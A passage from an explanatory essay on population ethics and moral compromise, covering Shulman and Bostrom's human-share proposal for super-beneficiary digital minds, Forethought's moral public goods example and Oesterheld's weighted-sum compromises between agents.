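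Not everyone will count all of these as gains in welfare, but the routes are different enough that at least one counts under most theories of welfare. If such minds exist, simple total utilitarianism implies that we should give them all our resources and let humanity die out once we are no longer useful.

The argument from abundance suggests a less drastic answer. Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies:

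- Humans get everything.
- Super-beneficiaries get everything.
- Super-beneficiaries get 99.99%, and humans get 0.01%.

For a total utilitarian, the third policy is about 99.99% as good as the second. Shulman and Bostrom think that humans might consider it at least 90% as good as having everything, because digital minds could make the world much richer. If the satisfaction formula is applied to humanity as a whole, human satisfaction under this policy depends on total resources. With 10,000 units in total, humans get one unit and are 63% satisfied. With about 23,000, they are 90% satisfied, and with a million, they get a hundred units and are almost completely satisfied.

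The compromise looks very good in percentages, but a total utilitarian who already has 99.99% of the resources values the next unit just as much as the first. If there are 10²² stars, the human share is 10¹⁸ stars, which the super-beneficiaries could use to create an enormous amount of welfare. A utilitarian therefore has a reason to agree to this policy when the alternative might be that humans get everything, but also has a reason to break the agreement once the humans can no longer enforce it.

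Shulman and Bostrom think that maintaining the agreement would be harder than reaching it. Digital minds could copy themselves quickly, so an equal basic income for every mind would soon fall below what a human needs to survive. If every mind had a vote, the digital minds would control taxation. A limit on copying might seem unfair to them, but humans would probably accept a similar limit on themselves if they could make a baby every few minutes from garden waste.

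Designers could also create digital minds that want to protect the human share. This may make the arrangement more stable, but Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it is objectionable to design minds to consent to it. The minds' approval also gives the arrangement little independent support, because their designers chose what they would approve of.

Some people would rather not create super-beneficiaries. If we have duties only to existing people, we have no duty to create such minds, and we may have a duty not to create them if they would take our resources. But once they exist, their interests count too. The observer in P faced the same problem when it had a reason to keep the number of city-lovers at 72 or below.

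### Compromises between people who want different things

The human share works as a compromise because limited resources can give humans everything they want, while super-beneficiaries can always use more. If both sides can always use more, dividing resources gives each only part of what it wants. Forethought suggests the two sides might look for a hybrid good. For example, if one person cares only about bliss and the other mostly about wisdom, they could create minds that are both blissful and wise.

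Suppose two people each control half of all resources. If they act separately, each gets half of the most they could get. If a blissful and wise population is 90% as good by each person's standard as a population designed for that person alone, they both get 90% by creating it everywhere. If it is only 40% as good, they do better acting separately. Creating a shared population can at most double what two people get, and a hybrid good that suits a hundred different values equally well is unlikely to exist.

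*Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a compromise that works better with more people. Each person has selfish wants but also cares slightly about something that everyone values, such as new civilizations full of flourishing minds. In the example, a person's score is

√x + 0.025y + 0.000000000005g

where x is what they spend on basic goods, y is what they spend on simulated copies of themselves, and g is everyone's total spending on the shared good. There are 10 billion people with $10,000 each. If they act separately, each spends $400 on basic goods and $9,600 on copies, for a score of 260. Nobody contributes to the shared good, since an extra dollar spent on copies is worth 5 billion times as much to them.

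If they agree to act together, however, the whole group contributes 10 billion dollars for each dollar one person contributes. Each person then spends $100 on basic goods and $9,900 on the shared good, and everyone's score rises to 505. Many slight concerns together outweigh strong personal preferences here, but only because each person ends up better off by their own standard.

The agreement is hard to enforce because someone who lets everybody else pay gets a score of 755. Forethought thinks the most reliable solution would be a government that taxes people to pay for the shared good. It also warns that people may cooperate on the wrong goals. A nationalist might value benefits to a nation of a billion people a hundred times as much as benefits that all 10 billion people care about. The nationalist would then gain more by cooperating with fellow nationalists, even though the larger group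 has ten times as many members. So a large coalition won't necessarily promote the welfare of all minds.

Bargaining also makes threats possible. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob gives her what she wants. An agent that cares about aggregate welfare is especially vulnerable, because anyone who can create misery has something to threaten it with. If misery counts for more than happiness, carrying out even a few such threats could cancel most of the good in the future.

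### Agreeing to a sum

People with different values can also agree to maximize one shared score. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld applies this idea to agents in distant parts of a very large universe. They can't communicate, but some reason in similar ways. If one agent helps the others when this sacrifices little of what it values, that is evidence that the others will do the same, so every agent can expect to gain.

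Oesterheld assumes that each agent has a utility function of the von Neumann–Morgenstern kind and that the compromise does too. If every agent likes one gamble at least as much as another, the compromise must also rank it at least as high. A version of Harsanyi's theorem then shows that the compromise is equivalent to a weighted sum:

u* = Σ λᵢuᵢ

Here uᵢ is agent i's utility function, λᵢ is its weight, and no weight needs to be negative.

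Like utilitarianism, this takes a sum, but it sums the agents' scores for the universe rather than the welfare of the minds in it. Suppose a total utilitarian makes a deal with the observer who adds 3 to total welfare for each kind of mind. With equal weights, their joint score is twice the total welfare plus 3 for each kind. The joint score isn't additive across minds, and neither is the observer's own score.

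The theorem doesn't determine the weights. An agent can put all the weight on its own utility function, but then there is no compromise. Partly favoring themselves can also leave agents worse off. Suppose each of two agents can take 10 units for itself or give the other 15, and each gives the other's gains half the weight of its own. Both take the 10, but each would have had 15 if they had been impartial.

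Giving agents' utility functions equal weight in a compromise is not always acceptable, because the result depends on how we scale the functions. One method sets each agent's worst outcome to 0 and best outcome to 1. Oesterheld objects that a millionaire would have no reason to accept equal weights on this scale with a beggar who wants different things. She would have to spend half her resources on his wishes, and he could do little in return. Oesterheld prefers weights that give everyone the same expected gain from the compromise, though how to measure that gain is still an open question. A utilitarian would not let the millionaire's bargaining position affect how much the beggar's welfare counts.

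Another of Oesterheld's examples shows how an agent can agree to maximize a sum without caring about the sum itself. Two agents will each control a machine that makes either strawberry or vanilla cake. The first agent likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the second has the opposite preference. Each can send itself one cake or send the other 1.2 cakes. Before they know the flavour, they agree to maximize the sum of their scores, so all the cake will go to whoever likes that flavour more.

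If the flavours are equally likely, keeping one's own cake has an expected value of 1.5, and the agreement has an expected value of 2.2. But if the flavour turns out to be vanilla and the first agent honours the agreement, it gets nothing and the second agent gets 2.2 vanilla cakes. The first agent would now prefer to have kept its own cake. Oesterheld thinks it should have committed to the agreement in advance. This seems right if the commitment makes the other agent cooperate, but the first agent still doesn't care how much cake the other one eats.

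The difference also matters for minds that are not parties to the deal. Oesterheld argues that helping those who don't cooperate in this way brings no such cooperation in return. An animal or a newly created mind might therefore count only because some party to the deal cares about it, whereas anyone who values total welfare would count it anyway.

Something similar can happen in an ordinary bargain. Suppose the forest-loving agent agrees to build cities on half its planets, and in return a total utilitarian agrees to plant some forests on its own planets. If the utilitarian loses all its planets before planting any forests, the agent may reasonably go back to planting forests on all of its own. If the agent had valued the city-lovers' welfare for its own sake, it would still have a reason to build the cities.
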